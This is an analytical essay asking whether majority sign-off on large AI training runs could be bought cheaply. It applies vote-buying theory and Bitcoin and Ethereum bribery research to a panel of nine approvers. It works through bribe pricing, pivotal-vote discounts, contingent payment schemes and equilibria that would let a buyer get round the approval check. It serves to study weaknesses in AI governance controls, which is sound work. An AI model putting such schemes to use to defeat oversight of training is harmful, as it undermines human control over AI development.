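# Bribing small approvers: can majority sign-off on AI training runs be bought for less than the approvers would lose?

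## Approval by quorum and the price of buying it

Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence would let developers start their largest training runs only after enough members of a panel had signed off, so that no single reckless or corrupt member could decide alone. An outsider might still try to buy the votes, and economists have long studied what that would cost in legislatures and committees. The price can be far below the sum of what the members would lose. Newman (2023) argued in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that a briber could win over a majority of Bitcoin miners, the operators whose computers jointly maintain that currency's ledger, for much less than they would lose together. Whether the same holds for a panel that signs off on AI training is an open question.

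### Training runs and compute

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of an enormous set of numbers. To produce one, a developer feeds a computer large amounts of data and has it repeatedly adjust those numbers until the model's outputs are good enough. Developers call this training, and a training run is one complete job. Compute is the processing power the job uses, usually counted in arithmetic operations.

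The compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts the largest run it knows of, which produced xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, but Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could by then complete 23 runs of that size every month. The most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

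Once a model is trained, its developer or a thief can copy it and run it on far less hardware than training required. A regulator who fears what a model might do therefore has good reason to step in before training starts, and compute is the obvious place to do so. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute governable. Outsiders can detect it, because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Suppliers can withhold it, which is hard to do with data or algorithms once they have spread. It is easy to measure, and only a handful of firms can carry out some of the key steps in making the chips. The paper also notes that small specialised models can be dangerous and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability,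 so a permission rule tied to compute reaches the biggest runs but misses much below them.

One of the more speculative ideas that Sastry and colleagues discuss is a shared start switch, which would let AI chips begin a large job only when it carried the cryptographic signatures of several parties. (A cryptographic signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check.) In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study rules enforced by a secure processor on the chip itself. They use "approver" for a party whose consent such a system requires. An approver may be a person, a state or any other body whose signature counts towards permission. Anyone who checks the signature can tell who gave it, but not why.

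### Five signatures out of nine

A k-of-n quorum rule gives permission when at least k of the n approvers sign. Any single approver can let a run through when k = 1, and every approver holds a veto when k = n. Vetoes make permission hard to buy, but Sastry and colleagues warn that they concentrate enormous power in each party that holds one and can block desirable progress. Designers thus have a reason to choose a value of k between these extremes, and a bare majority is the most familiar choice.

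Suppose a panel has nine approvers, and five signatures permit a training run. A buyer who would profit from a harmful run offers approvers money or favours for their signatures. Each approver would lose 10 if the run went ahead, in arbitrary units (say, millions of dollars). This loss covers everything the approver would suffer from the outcome, such as economic damage or weaker national security. No approver gains from the run, so without payment all nine have reason to refuse. Assume for now that approvers expect no punishment, disgrace or guilt for selling a signature, whatever the outcome.

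The total-loss bound is the sum of what all n approvers would lose if the approval went through, which is 90 for nine approvers who would each lose 10. A buyer with slightly more than 90 can always succeed, because signing can cause each approver a loss of at most 10, and the payment covers it. A sole decision-maker who bore the whole loss of 90 would also refuse any smaller offer. In *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994) compare an autocrat with five legislators who would each lose 10 if a certain statute passed. The autocrat, facing the combined loss of 50, would refuse anything less, while the five legislators might sell their votes for much less.

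The buyer needs only five of the nine approvers. The quorum loss is the sum of the losses of the k approvers who would lose least, which here is 5 × 10 = 50. The buyer can secure approval by paying each of those five slightly more than they would lose, whatever the other four do and whatever the five believe about one another.

If seven signatures were necessary, the quorum loss would be 70, and if all nine were, it would equal the total-loss bound. Unequal losses widen the gap between the two sums. If the nine approvers would lose 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18, the total would still be 90, but the five with the least at stake would lose only 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30 between them. A buyer who knew this would go to them first.

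### Why the price may fall below 90

There are three separate reasons to expect a price below the total-loss bound. The buyer needs only five signatures, each approver may doubt that one vote matters, and the person who signs may bear only part of the loss to the body they sign for.

The drop from 90 to 50 follows from the rule alone. Four approvers lose 40 between them and receive nothing, since their refusal cannot stop the run. Dal Bó (2004) proved in *Bribing Voters* that, with identical voters under majority rule, a buyer must fully compensate a bare majority if the buyer can offer only a flat sum for each vote and wants every paid voter to have reason to accept no matter what the others do. For the panel of nine, that minimum is 50.

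Doubt about one's own influence can take the price lower. A vote is pivotal when it decides the outcome, and under a five-of-nine rule that happens to an approver only when exactly four of the other eight have signed. With a payment of b for signing, an approver faces these results:

| Other approvers who sign | Result of signing | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | b | 0 |
| exactly 4 | b − 10 | 0 |
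| 5 to 8 | b − 10 | −10 |

The run fails either way in the top row and goes ahead either way in the bottom row, so in both rows signing leaves the approver better off by b. Signing causes the approver a loss only in the middle row, where it decides the outcome. An approver who cares only about the outcome and the money will therefore sign when b exceeds the loss multiplied by the chance of being pivotal. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) use this condition for committee members in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*. *B-Privacy* (2025), which analyses bribery in weighted voting, calls a voter's likelihood of affecting the outcome "pivotality".

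Suppose an approver thinks each of the other eight is as likely to sign as not, independently of the rest. The approver is pivotal only if exactly four of the others sign, which happens in 70 of the 256 equally likely combinations, or about 27 per cent of the time. Any payment above 2.7 is then worth taking. An approver who is nearly sure how the vote will go, in either direction, sees almost no chance of being pivotal and should accept a very small payment.

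This discount can't be multiplied by the previous one to give a price of about 14 for five signatures. If a buyer openly pays five approvers and the other four are certain to refuse, all five are pivotal. Each knows that backing out would stop the run, so each can hold out for the full 10. To exploit approvers' doubt about whether they are pivotal, the buyer needs spare signatures, or at least approvers who expect some. Paying for spares can still be worthwhile. Louis-Sidois and Musolff describe a three-member committee with a two-vote threshold, whose members keep the size of their losses private. With such a committee, a buyer who wants to be certain of the result spends less than half as much by paying all three members as by paying two.

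Economists attribute these low prices to the voting externality, the part of the harm from a vote that falls on people other than the voter. When an approver's signature decides the matter, the signer loses 10 and the other eight approvers lose 80 between them. The signer has no selfish reason to charge the buyer for the 80. Rasmusen and Ramseyer compare legislators in this position to firms whose competition drives the price of their product down to the cost of supplying it, except that each legislator's cost depends on how the others vote.

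The discount from representation would exist even if one signature were enough, because officials sign on behalf of states and agencies. Suppose a state would lose 10 from a run, but the delegate who signs for it would personally bear only 1 of that. An offer slightly above 1 may then secure the signature, even from a delegate who is certain to be pivotal, and bribing five such delegates would cost little more than 5. The total-loss bound remains 90, since the approvers are the states. Newman notes a similar gap in Bitcoin mining, where a pool manager may direct many miners' computing power while keeping a small share of the earnings.

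Delegates can also have more to lose than the bodies they represent. A bribe that comes to light may end a delegate's career or lead to prison, whether or not the run happens, and this risk raises the price. If approvers who each bear the full loss of 10 also expected a personal loss of 9, buying five signatures outright would take 5 × 19 = 95, which is more than the total-loss bound of 90. The claim that 90 is always enough holds only when personal losses are zero or small. Whether it holds for real approvers depends on how large those losses would be, which is an empirical question.

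### Money in reserve, and harm outside the panel

A buyer who expects to pay little still needs a reserve, which is the money to pay if things go badly. Some offers work because the event that triggers a large payment never happens. In a blockchain voting example from *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015), the briber ends up paying nothing, provided that voters believe the promise. They will believe it only if there is money to back it.

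In the panel of nine, a buyer could promise 10 to every approver whose signature is pivotal and a token sum to any other approver who signs. If all nine sign, nobody is pivotal and the buyer owes only the token sums. If exactly five sign, all five are pivotal and the buyer owes 50. So the buyer might expect to pay almost nothing and still need a reserve of 50. The average cost of the signatures doesn't show whether a given buyer could raise that much and convince the approvers of it.

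None of these sums measures how harmful the run would be. The total-loss bound counts only the approvers' own losses. If the run in the example did a total of 10,000 in damage to people outside the panel, the bound would still be 90, and a buyer who paid the full 90 for permission would be paying less than a hundredth of that damage. Sastry and colleagues present shared control partly as a way to stop lone actors from taking steps with "massive externalities". Sharing control among nine parties does not make them bear those externalities, and a panel of experts with little personally at stake would have a low bound however dangerous the run.

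The full bound of 90 may not be a lot of money to the buyer. If the unit is a million dollars, it is well below the hundreds of millions that the most expensive runs cost, so a determined developer might be able to pay it. The bound is still useful for comparison because it is the price that one official who bore all nine losses would demand. A lower price means that dividing the decision among nine approvers has made permission cheaper to buy. Newman concluded that dividing control among miners has this effect and saves the briber a large amount. That argument depends on each miner controlling a tiny share of the whole, and it is not obvious that it holds for nine approvers who each have a ninth of the votes.

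## Why small Bitcoin miners can be bribed for less than they lose

Bitcoin records payments on a public list, the blockchain, instead of in a bank's accounts. Computer operators called miners compete to extend the list. About every ten minutes, one miner wins the right to add a batch of payments, called a block, and collects a reward in new bitcoins and fees. Winning is random, with odds proportional to computing power, so a miner with 1 per cent of the total power wins about 1 per cent of the blocks.

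When two versions of the list exist, Bitcoin's software directs miners to follow the longer one. In a majority attack, someone with more than half of the computing power builds a different continuation from an earlier block and overtakes the original. Payments made since that block vanish from the official list, and the attacker can spend the same coins again. Mining therefore resembles a quorum rule in which votes are weighted by computing power and just over half is enough. An attacker can supply that power or bribe existing miners to lend theirs.

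### Budish's bound

Budish (2025), in *Trust at Scale*, worked out how much a system like Bitcoin must spend to make majority attacks unprofitable. Anyone can start mining, so newcomers keep joining until the miners' combined spending roughly equals their rewards. An outside attacker has to outspend all of them for as long as the attack lasts. Together, these conditions mean the reward for every block must be large compared with what an attacker could gain from one attack, even when nobody is attacking.

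In Budish's main example, recipients wait an hour before they hand anything over, and the attacker reverses an hour's worth of payments. The cheapest such attack costs about as much as mining 20 blocks, so to deter it, each block reward has to be at least 5 per cent of the sum at risk. To deter a theft of 1 billion dollars, miners would have to earn 50 million dollars a block, or 2.6 trillion a year. In recent years they have earned about 250,000 dollars a block, which by the same ratio deters thefts of up to 5 million. Chicago Booth Review's *The High Price of Securing the Blockchain* compares the arrangement to paying guards to protect a bank because there are no police.

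Budish argues that nobody has robbed Bitcoin yet because an attacker may lose more than the running costs. Bitcoin mining uses specialised machines that have almost no other use, so they would become worthless if an attack destroyed confidence in the currency. Budish puts their total value at about 12.5 billion dollars. An attacker who stood to lose that much would face costs about 2,500 times higher than the running costs alone.

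Newman, who was responding to a 2018 version of Budish's paper, applies the same two costs to a briber who hires existing miners. (The attacker in Budish's equations is a single outsider who brings the computing power and bribes nobody.) The formula needs three symbols:

- R is the reward for mining one block.
- T is the length of the attack, counted in blocks.
- v is the value of all the miners' future income, counted in block rewards and discounted because later income is worth less than income today.

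A miner with a share s of the total mining power expects to earn TsR while the attack lasts and vsR afterwards. Paying the miner (T + v)sR makes up for losing both. All the miners' shares add up to 1, so paying everyone costs (T + v)R. This is Budish's bound as Newman states it. It corresponds to the total-loss bound for a panel of approvers, plus the rewards that miners give up during the attack.

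Newman sets v at 158,000, the number of blocks in a little over three years. Counting only a few years makes sense because the block reward halves roughly every four years and competitors keep buying faster machines. With T at 2,500, the bound is 160,500R, which was roughly a million bitcoins, or 25 billion dollars, in 2023.

The figure rests on Newman's assumption that a successful attack permanently ends all mining income, which is the assumption that makes bribery look most expensive. In *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024), the price falls only if the attack is visible and the market treats it as severe. If the currency partly recovered, miners would lose less, and both Budish's bound and the necessary bribes would be lower.

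### What one miner's choice changes

Suppose that a miner expects future income worth U if Bitcoin survives, plus a much smaller amount u in rewards during the attack. Newman sets out what the miner keeps, before any bribe, as follows:

| Miner's choice | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 0 | U |
| Refuse | u | U + u |

In either column, joining costs the miner only u. The miner loses the large sum U if the attack succeeds, but one small miner has little influence over that. If joining raises the chance of success by at most ε, the expected loss from joining is at most u + εU. Budish's bound assumes the attacker pays each miner u + U, which would be the right price if each miner alone decided whether the attack succeeded.

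Newman writes f for a miner's own estimate of the chance of being pivotal. The payment needed to bribe a miner with share s then drops to (T + fv)sR. The briber can choose a single value of f high enough to win over miners with comfortably more than half of the mining power, and offer everyone the corresponding rate. The total payment is then at most (T + fv)R.

If a hundred miners each hold 1 per cent of the mining power, fully compensating each one would cost 25R for the rewards lost during the attack and 1,580R for future losses, or 1,605R in all. But if each miner puts its chance of being pivotal at 1 per cent, the compensation for future losses falls to 15.8R and the total payment to 40.8R. Bribing all hundred would then cost 4,080R, about 2.5 per cent of Budish's bound.

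The chance f is put at 1 per cent because Newman argues that it should roughly equal the miner's share of the power, since a miner has no reason to expect support for the attack to be close to half. Similarly, an approver on the panel of nine would believe that any number of the other eight, from none to all, is equally likely to sign. The chance of exactly four signing would then be one in nine, or about 11 per cent, compared with 27 per cent if each signature is treated as a coin toss. So f depends heavily on what people believe about one another. Miners who expected a close contest would want a larger bribe than Newman estimates, while miners who were sure the attack would succeed would put f at zero and need compensation only for u.

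If f equals s, a miner's expected loss of future income from joining is s × vsR, or vs²R. This grows with the square of the miner's size, because a bigger miner is more likely to tip the result and also has more to lose if the attack succeeds. The expected damage to all miners grows only linearly with size, because it is the chance of tipping the result, s, times the total loss, vR. For a miner with 1 per cent of the power, the expected loss is 15.8R and the expected damage is 1,580R, so 99 per cent of the damage falls on others. This is the voting externality again, and the share that falls on others grows as miners get smaller. A miner with 10 per cent of the power would want 1,580R for the risk to future income. If that miner were split into ten equal, independent miners, they would want 158R in total.

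### Paying block by block

The calculation so far assumes that each miner decides only once. In a real attack, miners would watch the two chains grow and could switch sides as one gained on the other. Newman therefore models the attack as a multi-step game. The attacking chain starts some way behind and wins if it catches up within T blocks. At each step, a randomly selected miner adds a block to one of the chains, with bigger miners more likely to be selected. Some miners always defend the original chain, either on principle or because they are too big to bribe cheaply.

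Under Newman's payment rule, the briber replaces the ordinary reward R for every block on the attacking chain, so no miner loses current income by joining. The briber also pays a bonus that changes with the state of the race. The bonus is based on the largest miner worth bribing, and equals the difference between that miner's expected future income if the attacking chain is one block closer to winning and if it is one block further away. Smaller miners have proportionally less at stake, so the same bonus is more than enough for them.

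Newman works out the bonuses backwards from the last step. If the race comes down to the final block, the miner who places it decides the outcome for every miner, including themselves. When the largest bribed miner has 5 per cent of the power, the bonus for that block is 0.05 × 158,000R, or 7,900R. The bonus is smaller at earlier steps because a single block may not affect the outcome. Newman proves that with these bonuses, every uncommitted miner does best by joining at every step, and that this is the only equilibrium in which they all plan rationally for every later step. Because the miners can all foresee this, they expect the attack to succeed almost regardless of what any one of them does, and the bonuses needed to keep them in it become tiny. The scheme is related to the promise to pay approvers in full only when their signatures are pivotal.

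Newman estimates the cost of reversing 150 blocks of Bitcoin's history, about a day's worth, under two sets of assumptions:

| | 40% of power always honest | 20% of power always honest |
|---|---|---|
| Largest miner bribed | 5% of power | 3% of power |
| Time limit T | 2,500 blocks | 400 blocks |
| Chance that the attack fails | at most 1 in a trillion | at most 1 in 10 million |
| Expected cost | at most 1,942R (310 million dollars) | about 207R (33 million dollars) |
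| Worst case | 2.38vR (60 billion dollars) | about 0.83vR (21 billion dollars) |
| Budish's bound | 160,500R (about 25 billion dollars) | 158,400R (about 25 billion dollars) |

With 40 per cent of the power always honest, the expected cost is about 1.2 per cent of Budish's bound. The attacking chain gains slowly on the original because it gets only six in every ten new blocks. Catching up takes 750 blocks on average, or a little over five days. Bribed miners produce about 450 of those blocks, so 450R of the expected cost just replaces their ordinary rewards. The remaining 1,492R or so, paid as bonuses, is all that the briber expects to pay for a future income of 158,000R. With only 20 per cent always honest, the expected cost is 207R, of which 200R replaces ordinary rewards and only 7R goes on bonuses.

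The worst case is much more expensive for the briber. If bad luck leaves the two chains close in length as the time limit approaches, each block has a real chance of deciding which chain wins, so each bonus is large. The briber may pay for a block, see an honest miner cancel it out, and have to pay for the next one too. The total is not limited by what the miners would lose, and when 40 per cent of the mining power is always honest, it can exceed twice Budish's bound.

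Such a run of luck is extremely unlikely, but a reserve that covered every case would have to be nearly 200 times the expected cost. Newman suggests that the briber might insure against the risk, but it would be difficult to find an insurer for 60 billion dollars, especially for a scheme that Newman thinks is probably illegal in the United States. So only a very rich briber, or one whose promises the miners trust for some other reason, could bribe them at the low expected cost.

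Another weak point is the assumption that miners with 60 per cent of the power are each small enough to bribe and act separately. Miners guard information about who controls how much capacity, and Newman doesn't claim to know the real distribution.

### The same argument with infinitely small miners

In a 2023 draft, *Can open decentralized ledgers be economically secure*, Leshno, Pass and Shi reached the same conclusion with a shorter argument. Their model has so many miners that no single miner affects the result. A briber publicly offers slightly more than the ordinary reward for each block on the attacking chain and pays whether or not the attack succeeds.

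If the attack succeeds, miners who stayed on the original chain earn nothing, because the network discards their blocks. If it fails, they earn the ordinary reward, which is slightly less than the bribe. Accepting is therefore better in both cases. An attack may also do enormous harm to the currency, but a miner too small to affect the outcome suffers the same share of that harm either way, so the harm gives it no reason to refuse. The briber collects the ordinary rewards for the blocks on the winning chain, which cover almost all of the bribes, so the net cost can be made as close to zero as the briber likes.

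Leshno and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons, in which each member of a group gains by doing something that harms them all, as when herders overgraze a shared pasture. They also consider a bribe slightly below the ordinary reward. Each miner then does best by doing what they expect the others to do, so there are two stable outcomes, one where everyone joins the attack and one where everyone stays honest. A briber who could convince miners that the others would join would even make money on the bribes.

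A net cost of zero is a limiting case, and it depends on more than the size of the miners. The briber recovers the ordinary rewards in full only if those coins still sell at their old price after the attack, which is unlikely if the currency collapses. Newman's calculation doesn't assume that the briber recovers them. It also allows for miners with up to 5 per cent of the mining power, so it is the better guide to a group in which each member has at least some influence.

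A majority attack can also be cheap without bribery. Gans and Halaburda (2023), in *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains*, found that the rewards an attacker earns can equal or slightly exceed the cost of the attack. They concluded that blockchains have to rely on social forces outside the software for their security.

In *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails*, a later version of their paper, Leshno, Pass and Shi (2024) credit Newman with making the bribery argument independently. They propose limiting what a bribed majority can do, rather than making bribes more expensive. Under their change to Bitcoin's rules, a computer would wait before treating a payment as final and would never reverse it afterwards, however long the rival chain grew. If the computer saw a conflict during the wait, it would stop adding payments. A bribed majority could then halt the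 system, and its users would need outside help to restart it, but the majority could no longer rewrite what others had accepted as final.

### What pushes the price back up

Nobody had carried out such an attack on Bitcoin or Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, when Leshno and colleagues revised their paper in March 2025. Newman's price of 310 million dollars is therefore theoretical, and both papers give several reasons the real price could be higher.

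Large miners are the most direct obstacle to bribing miners for less than they lose. Leshno and colleagues give the extreme example of a miner so big that its help decides whether the attack succeeds. The briber would have to cover that miner's entire loss from the fall in the currency's value, as in Budish's bound. Mining is fairly concentrated in practice, which protects Bitcoin against bribes even though it conflicts with the ideal of spreading control widely.

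Newman finds that a cheap attack remains feasible even when the largest bribed miner has 20 per cent of the mining power, as long as miners who are always honest have no more than 25 per cent and the race can go on for long enough. The race has to be long because luck evens out over many blocks, which makes the result predictable. Such an attack would also be fragile, since two miners with 15 per cent each could prevent it by acting as one.

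Miners might organise in advance, for example by promising to defend the original chain until a certain number of others had defected. Newman doubts that they could make such a promise binding, and conjectures that the briber could get round any such agreement by redesigning the payments. That conjecture is unproven, so it is less clear whether bribery would work against an organised defence.

Joining a pool can also make bribery easier, because the pool's operator may have little at stake. An operator who keeps 1 per cent of the profits from a pool with 30 per cent of the mining power has as much to lose as an independent miner with 0.3 per cent. Under Newman's payment rule, such an operator would take part even if the pool were a hundred times larger than the biggest independent miner worth bribing. Concentration therefore raises the price of a bribe only where the person who decides also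 bears the loss.

The law could also raise the price of a bribe. Newman expects that in the United States organising such an attack would count as market manipulation, and that joining one might bring civil and criminal liability. Miners would expect to be penalised for selling their support whatever the outcome, so the briber couldn't reduce this deterrent by persuading them that their choices make no difference. But it works only if the authorities can identify the miners and reach them, and *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* warns that it is hard to establish that a bribe took place.

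Some miners might also refuse a bribe on principle. Newman is sceptical, and points out that miners did not leave the pool F2Pool in large numbers after it manipulated the timestamps on its blocks for a small gain. This is weak evidence, because staying with a pool that cheats a little is much less serious than helping to destroy the currency one earns a living from.

Leshno and colleagues rely more on Bitcoin's users, who could notice the attack, agree to ignore the false chain and restore the old one by hand. Newman objects that users would probably act too late to stop the attacker from profiting, and that they couldn't prevent repeated sabotage. Budish adds that a currency that needs a trusted group to rescue it has given up the anonymous, decentralised trust it was meant to provide. If users did act in time, a briber seeking profit would have no reason to attack. But bribing each miner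 would still cost just as little, so a briber who only wanted to cause chaos might go ahead.

### Deposits that a cheater forfeits

Since 2022, Ethereum's participants have voted on new blocks with deposits of its currency instead of computing power. If someone signs two conflicting versions of the list of transactions, the software can destroy that person's deposit, a penalty known as slashing. Anyone can prove the offence because both signatures are on record.

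Small miners can ignore a fall in the currency when they decide whether to take a bribe, because it hits honest and bribed participants alike. Slashing, by contrast, takes deposits only from those who cheated. Newman estimates that it brings the price of an attack on Ethereum's recent history back close to Budish's figure, because the attacker has to pay each bribed participant for the whole deposit rather than for a small change in the odds that the currency falls.

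This protection works best if the currency keeps its value. In Newman's payoff table for Ethereum, participants end up with nothing after a successful attack, whether they joined or refused, because their deposits become worthless. Someone certain that the attack would succeed and ruin the currency would have no deposit worth protecting, and might again accept a very small bribe. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) similarly separates attacks that are expensive only because the currency collapses from attacks that are expensive even if it doesn't.

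The penalty also has to reach cheaters before they can withdraw their deposits. A new block on Ethereum needs signatures from participants who hold at least two-thirds of the deposits. If two conflicting blocks pass, holders of at least a third of the deposits must have signed both, and the software can identify them. But as Budish explains, attackers who control two-thirds or more can delay the penalty until they have withdrawn their deposits. Against attackers who control less than two-thirds, the penalty can work without hurting honest participants if messages between computers reliably arrive within a known time.

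Slashing is also much weaker against people who refuse to sign. Holders of more than a third of the deposits can stop new blocks by staying silent, and nobody can prove that their computers haven't just failed. Ethereum does penalise long silences, but the penalties build up slowly. Budish calculates that blocking the system for a day would cost 0.09 per cent of the honest participants' total deposits, and blocking it for a week would cost 4.68 per cent.

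The total value of the deposits is therefore a poor measure of what an attack would cost. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain* (2025) describes as a common misconception the idea that this total, about 115 billion dollars, is Ethereum's security budget, and presents three bribery schemes that exploit the difference between the two. A deposit raises the price of a bribe only to the extent that its owner expects accepting the bribe to make losing the deposit more likely.

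## What one committee vote costs

An approver on a panel has no block rewards to give up, so the price of a signature is easier to work out than the price of a miner. The plainest way to buy one is a flat offer. The buyer openly promises every approver the same sum for signing, makes all the offers at once, and pays everyone who signs whether or not the run goes ahead. (An offer that pays more for a decisive vote works differently, and Dal Bó (2007) showed that it can cost the buyer nothing.)

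### The price formula

The formula has four quantities:

- b is the payment for signing.
- L is what the approver would lose if the run went ahead.
- c is the approver's personal cost, meaning whatever they expect to suffer from selling the vote regardless of the outcome.
- f is the approver's own estimate of the chance of being pivotal, as in Newman's calculation for miners.

Without a personal cost, the condition for signing is the earlier one, b > fL. A personal cost comes on top of that in full, because the approver suffers it whether or not the vote is pivotal. The approver therefore signs when

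b > fL + c

Someone who would lose 10 from the run and 2 from selling their vote will want a bribe of at least 2, even if they are certain their vote makes no difference.

Rasmusen and Ramseyer also let the personal cost depend on the outcome. Voters angry about a bill that passed may blame the whole legislature, so a yes vote can hurt a legislator more if the bill fails than if it passes. Suppose voting yes costs 3 if the bill fails and 1 if it passes, on top of any loss from the bill itself. Ignoring the chance of being pivotal, a legislator would then gain from an offer of 2 only if they think the bill is more likely to pass than fail. Legislators' expectations about each other's votes can therefore affect both terms in the formula.

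### Beliefs about the other eight

In the panel of nine, with a loss of 10 each and no personal cost, three beliefs about the other approvers give very different prices:

| Belief about the other eight | Chance of being pivotal | Price of one signature | Price of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each signs on a coin flip | 0.273 | 2.73 | 24.6 |
| Any number of signatures is equally likely | 0.111 | 1.11 | 10 |
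| Each signs with probability 0.95 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.03 |

The coin-flip figure is the 70 in 256 from earlier. Researchers who measure voting power often start by assuming that each vote is a coin flip. *Voting Power with District Plus At-Large Representation* (Miller, 2008) goes through the same 256 combinations for an election with nine voters.

The middle row, also from earlier, suits an approver who has no idea how the others lean. *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote* (Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2016) describes voters who all say yes with the same probability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Every number of yes votes is then equally likely.

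The last row requires four of the eight to sign and four to refuse, and each refuses one time in twenty. There are 70 ways to choose the four who sign, so the chance is 70 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05⁴, or about 0.0004.

That last price is sensitive to small doubts about how colleagues will vote. Suppose an approver is 95 per cent confident that each colleague will sign with probability 0.95, but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that each will sign with probability 0.5. The approver's chance of being pivotal rises about 40-fold, to 0.014, and nearly all of that comes from the second possibility.

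*Casting the Decisive Vote*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same problem in elections. In a US presidential election the size of the one in 2004, if each voter independently had a 50.5 per cent chance of choosing the same candidate, the chance of a decisive vote would be about 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹. If that 50.5 per cent were exactly 50 per cent, the chance of a decisive vote would be roughly 1 in the square root of the number of voters. The essay avoids both extremes by using the chance that the less likely side wins to derive a minimum chance of a decisive vote. It assumes that the probabilities of the possible vote counts rise to a single peak and then fall.

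The same argument applies to the panel. Suppose an approver thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that five or more of the other eight will sign. That 10 per cent is spread over four possible counts, five to eight, so they average 2.5 per cent each. If the distribution peaks at four or below, a count of four must be at least that likely. An approver with 10 to lose would then want a bribe of at least 0.25. The price falls to almost nothing only if approvers regard the result as practically settled.

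The exception is a panel whose members tend to vote the same way. If they confer beforehand, or all rely on the same technical assessment, they may nearly all sign or nearly all refuse. An approver might then have no idea which way the decision will go but still be confident that it won't be close. Such a two-peaked pattern is very implausible for elections, according to the essay, but it is easier to imagine in a panel of nine.

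Partial agreement has a milder effect. Le Breton and colleagues also study electorates divided into groups whose members share an unknown leaning. If the nine approvers formed three groups of three, each approver's chance of being pivotal would be 10 in 48, or 0.208, by their formula. The price of one signature would then be 2.08, between the first two rows of the table.

### What happens as the panel grows

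Suppose the total loss stays at 90 but the panel divides it among more members. Each then has less to lose and is also less likely to be pivotal. These are the costs of buying every member under a simple majority rule, again with no personal costs:

| Members | Loss per member | Total price, coin-flip beliefs | Total price, any count equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 24.6 | 10 |
| 101 | 0.89 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
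| 10,001 | 0.009 | 0.7 | 0.009 |

A larger panel costs less to bribe in total because each member is less likely to cast the deciding vote. Splitting the same loss among more members wouldn't lower the total by itself, since the buyer has to pay more people. If members vote as if by coin flip, the chance of casting the deciding vote is about 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of members, so a panel a hundred times larger costs a tenth as much. If every vote count is equally likely, the chance is 1 divided by the number of members, so the larger panel costs a hundredth as much.

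*The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) compares the coin-flip model with state-level results of US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. In the model, quadrupling the electorate halves the typical winning margin as a share of the vote. In the curve that best fitted the data, it reduced the margin by only about a fifth. Large elections are therefore close less often than the model predicts, so the coin-flip column probably overstates the price of buying a very large voting body. State elections are weak evidence about a panel of nine, whose members may know one another's views.

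A very large panel is cheap to bribe only if its members have almost no personal reason to refuse. If each member also wants 0.1 for the risk or guilt of selling a vote, this adds 0.9 to the price of bribing nine members but 1,000 to the price of bribing 10,001. Bribing the larger panel would then cost more than ten times the total-loss bound, even though its members' votes hardly affect the outcome.

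### The same offer can succeed or fail

All these prices assume fixed beliefs about how the other approvers will vote, but an open offer should change those beliefs. Suppose the buyer offers 3 to each of nine approvers who treat one another's votes as independent coin flips. The offer exceeds 2.73, so all nine sign, and their beliefs prove wrong. Approvers who thought it through would instead estimate how the others will vote after seeing the offer.

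A set of choices is an equilibrium if no approver could do better by changing only their own choice. If personal costs are zero and everyone knows that each approver would lose 10, an offer of 3 to each of the nine has at least two kinds of equilibrium.

In one outcome, all nine approvers sign. Each expects the other eight to sign, so refusing would mean giving up 3 without stopping the run. The same reasoning holds for an offer of 0.01. The buyer needs only six approvers who expect one another to sign, because each then expects five other signatures, which is a majority without their own. The buyer can therefore pay almost nothing to bribe six people who would each lose 10.

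In the other case, five approvers refuse and four sign. Each of the five knows that four have already signed, so signing would earn them 3 but lose them 10 by completing the majority. They can hold out against any offer below 10. The four who signed keep their payments and lose nothing, because the run wasn't approved. The buyer has spent 12 without getting permission.

A pact in which all nine approvers refuse the bribe would not hold. Any one of them could break it and collect the money without changing the outcome, and so could three more, because approval takes five signatures. The panel therefore has to settle which five will refuse, and every approver would rather be one of the four who take the money.

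The five also have to trust one another. Suppose each thinks that every other member has a 5 per cent chance of taking a bribe. The chance that the other four all refuse, which makes the fifth pivotal, is 0.95⁴, or 0.81. An offer above 8.1 is then enough to tempt the fifth, compared with 10 if the members trusted one another completely.

Rasmusen and Ramseyer find a similar pair of outcomes in their legislature of five, where each member loses 10 if the bill passes and 5 from voting for a bill that fails. If all five expect the bill to pass, they vote yes for almost nothing. If all five expect it to fail, they vote no. Here a pact among all five to refuse does hold against small offers, because a lone yes voter would lose 5.

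In their account, a lobbyist can overcome the expectation that a bill will fail by paying three legislators 5 each, or 15 in total. A bill worth 14 to the lobbyist may therefore fail, while a bill worth 80 is sure to pass. But their table of payoffs covers only the cases where the other legislators all vote no or all vote yes, and omits the case where exactly two others vote yes. In that case, a third yes vote would pass the bill and cost that legislator 10. Three legislators who saw this would not all accept 5, so a lobbyist who wanted to be certain would have to pay them 30 in total, which would still be worthwhile for a bill worth 80.

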